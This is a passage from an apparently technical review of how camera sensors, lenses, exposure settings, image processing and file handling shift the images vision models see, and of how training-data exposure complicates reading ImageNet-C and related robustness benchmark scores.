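ImageNet-C alters finished photographs. When a developer moves a model to another phone, or uses the same camera in a darker room, the pictures change while the camera is forming them. This is a camera shift, a distribution shift that comes from a different sensor, lens, exposure setting or in-camera processing.

The evidence is clearest for camera settings. In a test with one real camera, training methods that raised a network's ImageNet-C accuracy by more than six points did not raise its accuracy on photographs taken with varied settings. There is less evidence about switching between devices, and the measured losses in accuracy range from under one point to almost nine.

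### From the scene to the file

A lens focuses light on a sensor, which turns the light into electrical charge and then into numbers. An image signal processor (ISP), in hardware or software, turns these raw readings into a finished colour picture. The camera then usually compresses the picture and saves it as a file.

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) separates the environment, the sensor and a later rendering step that includes compression. Real fog belongs to the environment, noise mostly to the sensor, and JPEG compression to rendering. ImageNet-C adds fog, noise and compression to the finished picture. Its fog therefore lies on top of the original photograph's noise and compression, whereas real fog changes the light before the camera adds either.

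Shutter speed, aperture and ISO control the brightness of a photograph. A slower shutter speed collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture, the opening in the lens, also collects more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. A higher ISO amplifies the signal from the sensor without collecting more light.

### Why dark areas are noisier

Even a perfect sensor would give noisy readings, because light arrives as separate photons at random times. If a spot on the sensor receives 100 photons on average, the count in a single exposure will fall between 90 and 110 about two times out of three. The variance of such a count, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals its average. Engineers call this shot noise. The circuits that read the sensor add read noise, which is equally strong in dark and bright areas. For a raw reading $y$ with average value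 $s$, the usual model is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=a\,s+b.$$

The term $a\,s$ is the shot noise, and $b$ is the read noise. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) uses this model in RAW-Bench, a corruption benchmark that alters raw readings before an ISP processes them. The benchmark also adds the small rounding error from storing each reading with 12 bits.

As an invented example of the model, suppose that $b=25$ and that $s$ counts the electrons that light releases in the sensor, so $a=1$.

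| Electrons released by light | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100.1 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 59% |

Noise is weaker in dark areas, but the signal shrinks faster, so relative noise, $\sqrt{as+b}/s$, increases. When the light falls to a quarter, relative noise roughly doubles if shot noise dominates and increases more if read noise does.

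The same arithmetic explains why photographs at high ISO look grainy. If a photographer cuts the exposure time to a quarter and raises the ISO fourfold, the amplification keeps the picture as bright as before but can't restore the missing light. A spot that released 1,000 electrons now releases only 250, and its relative noise rises from 3.2% to 6.6%.

### How processing changes the noise

The ISP changes both the strength of the noise and its pattern. Most sensors sit behind a grid of coloured filters, so each pixel records only red, green or blue. Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. If the ISP fills in a green value by averaging two neighbours with independent noise, the noise in the new value has a correlation of about 0.71 with the noise in each neighbour. White balance multiplies each colour by a different factor, which scales the noise in that colour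 by the same factor.

Noise removal smooths away fine grain and can leave larger blotches. JPEG compression then discards some of the fine detail in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. After these steps, the noise at one pixel is correlated with the noise at nearby pixels.

The tone curve, which brightens dark areas so that the picture looks natural, can even move the strongest noise from bright areas to dark ones. The sensor in the example has a brightest reading of 10,000 electrons. In its raw data, an area at 5,000 electrons has about six times as much noise as one at 100. A curve that raises each reading (on a scale from 0 to 1) to the power 1/2.2 is more than eight times as steep at the darker level, so it amplifies the noise there more. In the finished picture, the dark area has noise of about 1.6 brightness steps out of 255, and the bright area about 1.2.

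ImageNet-C's noise has a different structure from camera noise. Its Gaussian noise is equally strong in shadows and highlights, apart from clipping, and is independent for every pixel and colour. Its shot noise depends on brightness, but the program calculates it from the finished picture, so bright areas get the most. Neither type passes through demosaicing, noise removal or a tone curve.

The pattern of real noise also depends on the device. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows*, trained a program to imitate the noise of five smartphones, covering 34 combinations of phone and ISO setting. The images came from a 2018 collection, so the phones are old. They measured the mismatch between imitated and real noise with a divergence that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The mismatch was 0.029 when the program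 used the combination that best fitted a picture and 0.470, about 16 times as large, when it used a random combination. This comparison varies phone and ISO together, so it doesn't show how much two phones differ at the same ISO.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the differences matter for removing noise. They trained the same network on simulated noise from several programs and tested it on real smartphone photographs. The network scored 34.74 decibels when trained on noise from an earlier program that ignored correlation between neighbouring pixels, 37.22 when trained on noise from their own program, which includes it, and 37.63 when trained on real noise. Training on the uncorrelated noise left about twice the squared error of training on real noise. The two programs also differ in other ways, so correlation may not explain the whole gap.

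### 202,000 photographs of a screen

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on image changes produced by a real camera. They displayed 2,000 labelled pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed each picture many times, varying the ISO, shutter speed and aperture and switching two ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

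They set aside 1,000 of the pictures for testing. They photographed each one under two lighting conditions, using every combination of three ISO values (250, 2000 and 16000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The slowest shutter with the widest aperture collects about 2,560 times as much light as the fastest with the narrowest. They also took five automatic exposures under each lighting condition, for a total of 64 photographs per test picture. The other 1,000 pictures, used for training experiments, have 138 photographs each.

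Changing only the camera settings could take a model from mostly right to almost always wrong. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. With the lamps on, its accuracy was 79.0% for the five best settings and 4.5% for the five worst. Some photographs were so dark or overexposed that the object was no longer visible, and no classifier could be expected to name it.

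Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways. All six used cropping, resizing and flipping. Some added basic digital changes to colour and brightness, and some also added AugMix and DeepAugment, the two methods that distort training images in varied ways. For the last three, they replaced half of the training images with real photographs from the training part of ImageNet-ES, leaving out those too distorted to recognise. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same 200 classes.

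| Digital changes in training | Real photographs in training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | No | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic, AugMix and DeepAugment | No | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| None | Yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Basic | Yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Basic, AugMix and DeepAugment | Yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Compared with no digital changes, the full set raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 6.4 points and lowered ImageNet-ES accuracy by 0.5 points. That loss is too small to show that the methods do harm, but it is good evidence that the large gain on ImageNet-C did not carry over to this camera's settings. Someone choosing between the first and third networks by their ImageNet-C scores would have expected a clear improvement that did not appear on ImageNet-ES.

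Training on real photographs raised ImageNet-ES accuracy by 6.2 points, to 55.8%, but raised ImageNet-C accuracy by only 0.8 points. Adding digital changes to the real photographs lowered ImageNet-ES accuracy. Each kind of training mainly improved accuracy on the matching kind of test. The training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room, so the gain doesn't show that training on one camera's pictures would help with another's.

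The fine-tuning result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that simulated corruptions helped predict the accuracy of 44 classifiers on photographs of this kind. They compared existing models, whereas the fine-tuning experiment measures the effect of changing how a model is trained.

### Larger training sets and automatic exposure

The same paper contains contrary evidence from tests that Baek and colleagues ran on finished models from other developers. The table shows these models' accuracy in per cent on the original pictures, on pictures taken with automatic exposure, on average across all 27 manual settings, and with the best single manual setting for each model and lighting condition.

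| Model | Original | Automatic | All manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, more data plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2, largest | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The ResNet-50 trained with more data and both distortion methods scored 11.2 points higher than the ordinary one across the manual settings, and 21.1 points higher with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues take this as support for methods that aim at general robustness. But the training data and the distortion methods changed together, so either could be responsible. In the fine-tuning experiment, which held the data fixed, the distortions brought no benefit, so the larger dataset is the more likely cause. The comparison also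 has no ImageNet-C scores, so it can't show whether scores on the two benchmarks rise together.

The ordinary ResNet-50 did 18 points worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. Camera makers design automatic exposure to produce pictures that people like, but Baek and colleagues found that the settings that suited a model sometimes produced pictures too light for a person to make out easily. EfficientNet-B0 with its best setting did better than the large OpenCLIP model with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP has about 120 times as many parameters. The researchers chose each best setting by looking at the test results, so the best-setting results show what good settings could achieve, not what a camera would find by itself.

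Out-of-distribution detection could flag a camera's pictures when they become unreliable. Baek and colleagues tested five detection methods. ViM, one of the newer ones, did best on objects from unfamiliar classes but was among the worst on changed camera settings, where it often accepted pictures that the classifier got wrong. An older method, which checks only the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer, did better on changed settings.

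ImageNet-ES has limits, some of which Baek and colleagues point out. A screen gives out its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it would affect a real object, and a flat picture has no depth or shadows of its own. Every photograph also came from one camera setup, so the dataset can show what happens when settings change but not when the make of camera changes.

### Room light and vision-language models

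A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, removes one of these limits. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 pictures that did not emit light, under six lighting conditions instead of two. They used 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures for each condition, producing 192,000 photographs. The pictures are still copies of existing photographs, and the settings are the same as in the earlier test set.

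The 2025 paper uses both datasets to test Lens, a program that controls the camera instead of changing the model. It takes several photographs of a scene with different settings and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. Lens raised accuracy by up to 47.58 points compared with other ways of choosing settings or adapting the model. The best setting differed between models and between scenes, so no fixed setting could replace choosing one for each model and scene.

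In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the standard 16-pixel-patch version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They compared several ways to recover the lost accuracy. Their own method chooses the photographs whose internal representation in the model is most like that of ordinary images, then takes a vote over several of them.

| Method | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
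|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 48.98% | 37.65% |
| Lens | 82.45% | 61.13% |
| Method of Im and colleagues | 87.85% | 67.28% |

CLIP's accuracy on the original pictures was 87.6%. Good camera settings recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost when the pictures were photographed on a screen. For pictures that did not emit light, however, accuracy stayed about 20 points below the original even with the best method. Results from bright screens may therefore overstate how much camera control can help with ordinary objects.

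Im and colleagues also tried to imitate different exposures on a computer. They added digital changes in hue, saturation and brightness to seven existing methods that adapt CLIP to each test image. Across the two datasets, this lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons and raised it by 0.05 points in the other. A likely reason is that digital changes can't bring back detail the sensor never recorded. If an overexposed area has reached the highest possible value, darkening it afterwards produces a uniform grey. But the comparison with camera-based methods isn't quite even, since those methods had up to 27 photographs of each scene to choose from.

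### Different lenses

ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads each point of light into an even disk. Real lenses have aberrations, focusing errors that spread light into other shapes. Coma smears a point into a comet shape, and astigmatism stretches it in one direction. The shape also depends on the light's colour and the point's position in the picture, and aberrations are larger in lower-quality lenses.

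In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built OpticsBench, a benchmark of blurs that simulate coma, astigmatism, spherical aberration and trefoil. They tested various ImageNet classifiers, which performed very differently under these blurs than under disk-shaped defocus blur. So a good score on defocus blur doesn't establish that a model will perform well on images from a cheap lens. Training on the aberrations improved robustness to them on ImageNet-100. These blurs are still simulations, although they follow optical theory more closely than a disk does.

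RAW-Bench shows that the effect of a corruption also depends on the task. One of its corruptions, chromatic aberration, imitates a lens that focuses red, green and blue at slightly different places and leaves coloured fringes along edges. Cui and colleagues tested models trained only on uncorrupted raw images. Defocus blur lowered the object detection score by 49.7 points, and chromatic aberration lowered it by 14.5. For semantic segmentation, the drops were 19.8 and 23.2 points, so a developer who tested only object detection would have misjudged which corruption harms segmentation more.

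### Different sensors

Two sensors can record different colours from the same object because they respond differently to each wavelength. Cui and colleagues write the raw colour value as

$$x=\int_{\omega}\rho(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,L(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

where $\rho$ is the light that falls on the object at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ the share that the object reflects, $L$ the sensor's sensitivity, and $\omega$ the visible range. A new camera changes $L$ even when the scene and the light stay the same.

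To test this, they used another program to make raw images from one camera resemble those of an iPhone X or a Samsung Galaxy S9. The detection images came from a Nikon D3200 and the segmentation images from an iPhone XS Max. The table gives the models' scores, where higher is better. "Varied training" means that the model was also trained on raw images with changes in brightness, colour balance, noise and blur. Reconfig-ISP is a method that trains the ISP together with the model.

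| Task and model | Original camera | As iPhone X | As Galaxy S9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, raw input | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Segmentation, raw input | 57.55 | 54.21 | 48.80 |
| Segmentation, raw input, varied training | 56.46 | 55.79 | 54.74 |
| Segmentation, Reconfig-ISP | 57.58 | 53.19 | 55.07 |

Detection hardly changed, while segmentation lost up to 8.75 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the larger loss on the Galaxy S9 to differences in both its sensor and its ISP. The ISP is an unlikely cause here, because this model received raw data that no phone's ISP had processed. Similarity between sensors doesn't explain every result either, because Reconfig-ISP lost more on the iPhone X version than on the Galaxy version, even though the iPhone X and XS Max have similar cameras.

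Training with simple simulated changes reduced the drop in segmentation score on the Galaxy version from 8.75 points to 1.72, which suggests that such training can prepare a model for different sensor colours. But the Galaxy images came from a conversion program rather than a second camera, and the program may not reproduce differences in lenses, noise or faults. The small drops in detection score are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work equally well on a real phone.

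*UniISP* (2026) describes a trainable image signal processor that prepares raw images for both people and models. Its evaluation includes real photographs of outdoor scenes in low light, 3,200 from a Sony RX100 VII and 4,000 from a Nikon D750, with labelled people, bicycles and cars. On Nikon images, a system trained on Sony images scored 32.1 on a common 0-to-100 measure of detection accuracy, while the same system trained on Nikon images scored 38.4.

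The paper emphasises that the Sony-trained system came within 2.1 points of a detector trained directly on raw Nikon data. The 6.3-point gap between the same method with and without training on the target camera is more relevant for judging the effect of a new camera. It may still overstate that effect, because the two collections also differ in size and probably in content.

Phone makers' processing adds to these differences. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a paper on improving still frames from short phone videos, reports a score of 20.63 decibels when a model trained on OPPO phone images processed iPhone images. Brief further training on 60 iPhone images raised the score to 25.43 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the squared error by about two thirds. The test measured picture quality, so it doesn't show how much an object classifier's accuracy would have dropped.

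Even recognition models retain information about the camera that took a photograph. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tested this with pairs of photographs of the same object or scene, one from a modern smartphone and one from another type of camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find its partner in a collection. Every model did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other type. The shared camera traces made the model treat unrelated pictures as more similar.

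### Phones outside the laboratory

*LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested deepfake detectors, which try to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, on one million real smartphone photographs. Many recent phones use neural networks in their image signal processors (ISPs), and these networks leave traces similar to those in generated images. An earlier paper had therefore predicted that detectors would mistake more real photographs for generated ones when the phone used heavier neural processing.

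The test found the opposite pattern, with detectors raising fewer false alarms on photographs that had heavy neural processing. This isn't reassuring, because every photograph in that group came from a device released between 2018 and 2020, such as the iPhone XS or Galaxy S9. Those phones mainly combine several exposures to remove noise, and *LAION-Mobile* suggests that they caused fewer alarms because detectors mistake that noise for a sign of AI generation. Current flagship phones can also generate fine texture, and the test didn't cover that kind of processing, even with a million photographs.

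A low false-alarm rate can also mislead because a detector that calls every picture real never raises a false alarm. Results on a test that contains only real photographs therefore have to be read together with results on one that also contains generated images.

A similar problem affects phones used to estimate how cloudy water is, the subject of *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026). An enclosure can fix the lighting and the sample's position, but each phone still captures and processes the image with its own sensor and image signal processor (ISP). Good results on the phone that supplied the training images therefore don't show that the method will work well on another.

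The paper recommends photographing the same physical samples with both phones to separate the effect of the device from that of the sample. If researchers then calibrate the second phone, they must not use a sample's own known value to correct the prediction for that sample, because the corrected prediction would then depend partly on the value it is tested against.

### Decoding and resizing

The image can also change after the camera saves it, because different software decodes the JPEG and resizes the picture in slightly different ways before a model uses it. Some decoders use a faster approximation of the standard calculation. Resizing requires estimating colours at positions between the original pixels. The simplest method copies the nearest pixel, while others average several.

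*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences on more than 20 models. A ResNet-50 with 76.39% accuracy lost an average of 0.98 points when the decoder changed. When the resizing method changed, it lost an average of 0.75 points and a maximum of 1.69. A tiny network for small devices lost up to 9.31 points when only the resizing method changed. Combining the changes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.95 points, but that figure also includes changes inside the model, such as storing its numbers less precisely.

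Another experiment trained ResNet-50s with one resizing method and tested them with several. The methods come from two widely used software libraries, Pillow and OpenCV.

| Resizing in training | Pillow, averaging | OpenCV, averaging | Pillow, nearest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, averaging | 76.57% | 75.35% | 72.17% |
| A random method each time | 76.15% | 76.44% | 75.88% |

Switching between the two libraries lowered the score by 1.2 points, even though the averaging method is called "bilinear" in both. Training with randomly chosen methods almost removed the differences, but lowered the score by 0.4 points in the best case.

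General robustness methods did not reliably help. Training methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment reduced the losses from different decoders but not from different resizing. Adversarial training increased both losses. TENT, a method that adjusts a model during testing and had set a record on ImageNet-C, raised ResNet-50's average loss from a changed decoder from 0.98 to 4.81 points. *SysNoise* suggests that the original changes were so small that adjusting the model did more harm than good.

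### Noise in a JPEG file

The image storage format can change results on ImageNet-C itself. The accuracy of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network fell from 57% to 10% when they switched from adding noise in memory to using the released JPEG files. The effect is not limited to the most severe Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy averaged over all five severities.

| Noise | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
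|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |

Noise training raised accuracy by 27 to 29 points on images corrupted in memory, but by only 3 to 5 points on the JPEG files. Compression hurt the ordinary network much less than the noise-trained one, which had learned to handle noise that is independent at each pixel. Even light compression disturbs that independence.

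The overall ImageNet-C averages from this experiment are less comparable than these figures, because Ford and colleagues could not run motion blur, snow and frost in memory. Their in-memory average covers 12 corruption types, while the average for the files covers all 15. The three noise types appear in both versions, so the missing types cannot explain the large gap there.

Most phones and consumer cameras also compress their pictures, after an image signal processor has already made the noise correlated. In that respect, the lower scores on the JPEG files probably better indicate how the noise-trained network would handle real photographs.

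## What a score means when the training data are unknown

Ford and colleagues had added noise to their network's training images, so they could explain why it did so well on fresh noise. For many models now in use, nobody outside the developer knows what the training images looked like. A high score on a corruption benchmark may show that such a model can handle corruptions it was not trained on, or only that it was trained on the ones in the benchmark.

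Experiments with known training data show that training on the tested distortions can raise a score by 30 points while clean accuracy hardly changes. They also show that part of what a model learns from one set of distortions carries over to unfamiliar ones. When the training data are private, outsiders can't tell from the score how much came from training on the tested distortions and how much carried over from others.

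### The ImageNet-C protocol

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it, but they let researchers add any other training sets.

A high score is evidence that a model generalises to unseen corruptions only if those corruptions were absent from its training data. When researchers trained mainly on ImageNet, they could reasonably assume this for most of the 15 types, but not all, since JPEG compression is one of the types and ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files.

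The weak point of ImageNet-C's protocol is now its permission to add any other training set. A developer can train on hundreds of millions of web images, some of them grainy or blurred, without running ImageNet-C's code. The developer has arguably followed the protocol and has nothing to disclose, and may not know how many of the images are noisy.

### Two models with equal clean accuracy

In an invented example, models A and B both classify 85% of clean images correctly, but on ImageNet-C A scores 60% and B scores 70%. A's training data contained only clean photographs. B's may have included noisy ones, but its developer hasn't said. The table shows two of the many ways B could have reached its 70% average.

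| Model | Three noise types | Other twelve types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 67.5% | 60% |
| B, if it gains only on noise | 80% | 67.5% | 70% |
| B, if it gains equally on all types | 40% | 77.5% | 70% |

If a model improves only on noisy images, noisy training images are a likely explanation, but the network's design could also be responsible. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Multigrid networks, which process an image at several scales at once, clearly beat ResNets on noisy images, and they attribute this to the design. An equal gain on all corruption types doesn't rule out training on corrupted images, because web images contain many kinds of damage.

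The scores are compatible with at least these explanations:

- Model B learned features that also work on corruptions it has never seen.
- Its training images included the tested corruptions, either because they came with the web data or because the developer added them.
- Its training included different changes that happen to look similar.
- Its design, size or input resolution suits corrupted images.
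- Later fine-tuning changed how it answers.
- It trained on some of the test photographs themselves.

Models usually differ in several of these ways at once. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) predicts that a model that cuts images into tiles at several scales will withstand blur better than one with a fixed input size, but warns that the models also differ in scale and numerical precision. It cites a study of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

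Controlled retraining could separate the effect of noisy images from that of the design. Someone would train both designs twice, with and without noisy images, and keep everything else the same. Suppose the scores came out like this:

| Design | Without noisy training images | With noisy training images |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's | 60% | 69% |
| Model B's | 61% | 70% |

Training on noisy images would then account for nine of the ten points and the design for one. If B's design had instead scored 69% without noisy images, that would be good evidence that it generalises to noise. The experiment requires the training data, the training recipe and enough computing power, and for a closed model only the developer has all three.

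### Degrees of exposure

A model may have trained on images corrupted by the exact program used in the test, on the same corruption at another severity, on a related corruption, or on a few naturally noisy pictures among millions. Whether a corruption is "unseen" depends on which of these cases count as having seen it.

*BIRD* (2025), which transfers robust behaviour from a teacher network to a student, separates training corruptions from test corruptions by name. Its teachers are trained on 15 corruption types from the ImageNet-C family, and its students are tested on four "held-out" types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. These are the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. Speckle noise is not one of the 15 training types, but it is closely related to three of them, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

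However, training on one kind of image change doesn't necessarily help a model handle another that goes by the same name. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. A better test of exposure would measure how similarly two changes affect an image.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed such a measure. They began by training several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of image change, none of which was motion blur. The networks trained with shifted, sheared or rotated images still did much better under motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did not. The training procedure laid altered copies of a picture over one another, and several slightly shifted copies together look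 like a blur, so some training images resembled motion-blurred ones even though motion blur had been left out of the training procedure.

### Measuring similarity

To compare two image changes, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Write $h(x)$ for that list. An image change $t$ then has the average effect

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big],$$

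and two changes are similar if their average effects are close. The training changes are called augmentations. For a sample $A$ of augmentations and a corruption $c$ with random details, the minimal sample distance is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar training examples can be enough to lower the error on a corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The experiment used a small dataset and noise that was added deliberately, but if the same holds for web data, a small proportion of noisy pictures could lower the error on noisy test images.

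They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose augmentations came closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception. Some similarities were unexpected. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, also helped with glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and so resembles noise.

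This suggests that a method might do well on ImageNet-C largely because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ from the ten types least like the originals. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on both benchmarks (58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$), and they fixed the selection method before looking at results for the other training methods.

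All seven methods had higher error on the new corruptions than on the old ones, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The table shows how many points lower each method's error was than the ordinary network's on each benchmark.

| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
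| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its advantage and AugMix kept about three-fifths. Methods with more varied augmentations generally kept more. So a reduction in error on ImageNet-C usually reflects some generalisation, but the size of the reduction is a poor guide to how well the method generalises.

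The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, and their error changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points. Similarity between augmentations and corruptions can't fully explain the results, though, because Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training images in the texture of other pictures, kept only a third of its advantage even though its images look unlike any of the corruptions.

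The new benchmark's results also depend on which corruptions it includes. If it had left out two of its ten corruption types, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%.

### Corruptions in web-scale data

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and many openly documented vision models were trained on it or its successors. Li and colleagues searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, and easily found images resembling corruptions from all four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital damage). They conclude that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such data.

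Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that they expect to be very rare on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of matching colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other images.
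- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels, and the test-taker must choose among 16 broad categories such as "dog" or "boat". Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and did much better on the other three.

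They also fine-tuned one large model on the six distortions to check that the images were still recognisable. The model had already trained on two billion web images. This table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
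| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Clean images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57% to 88% after fine-tuning, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This is the clearest measurement here of the effect of training directly on the test distortions. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that the fine-tuned model was far better at handling unexpected inputs.

### How strong is the case that ImageNet-C is no longer novel?

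The search shows that LAION-400M contains corrupted images, but not how common they are or how much they help a model. Li and colleagues therefore add two quantitative arguments.

A test can be hard because it is unlike a model's training data or because it destroys information. Nobody can classify a photograph that has turned completely grey, however many grey pictures they have seen. One argument is that LAION-C is probably further than ImageNet-C from models' training data because the same models score lower on it, but lost information could also explain the lower scores. Li and colleagues also made LAION-C hard by design, setting the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

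An unfamiliar corruption isn't always harder for a model than a familiar one. Luminance Checkerboard is highly artificial, yet the model in the table scored 88.2% on it without special training. Noise is common on the web, but *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model with no adaptation correctly classified only 13.0% of images with Gaussian noise and averaged 25.7% over all 15 corruption types. That test is harder than the 16-category version of ImageNet-C that Li and colleagues used, so the numbers aren't comparable. Still, the CLIP results show that training on web images doesn't by itself make ImageNet-C easy.

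The other argument uses the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of how far apart two collections of images are. An encoder turns every image into a list of numbers, and each collection then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Li and colleagues found a distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. This supports their ranking of the two benchmarks, but ImageNet-C still differs from LAION, and no threshold marks where "out-of-distribution" begins. Part of the distance between LAION and ImageNet-C may also come from differences between LAION and ImageNet photographs that are unrelated to corruption.

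The result also depends on the encoder, which was a CLIP model. CLIP's training on captions may make it respond more to the foreign objects in Mosaic and Stickers than to fine grain. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a finding that common corruptions make CLIP's representations of different images bunch together as severity rises. This bunching changes the covariance in the formula, so the distance partly reflects how CLIP responds to corruption, not only what the web contains.

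The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a web-trained model has never seen ImageNet-C's corruptions, but it doesn't establish that exposure produced any particular model's score. LAION-C is a better test of unfamiliar changes, but it is less realistic. Its corruptions include mosaics of other photographs, which no camera produces, so a good LAION-C score is little evidence of how well a model handles fog or a dirty lens.

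### Removing similar images and retraining

The most direct way to measure exposure is to remove the suspect images and train again. Two studies have done this with CLIP models. Both studied sketches and other artistic renditions rather than noise or blur, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) added ImageNet to a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with about 200 million images. For each drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that image was. The remaining dataset was therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

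Deleting the 8.3 million training images that most closely matched the test images, about 4% of the total, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet would score roughly 14% at the same level of ordinary accuracy, so the deleted images explained about 5 points of a 36-point advantage.

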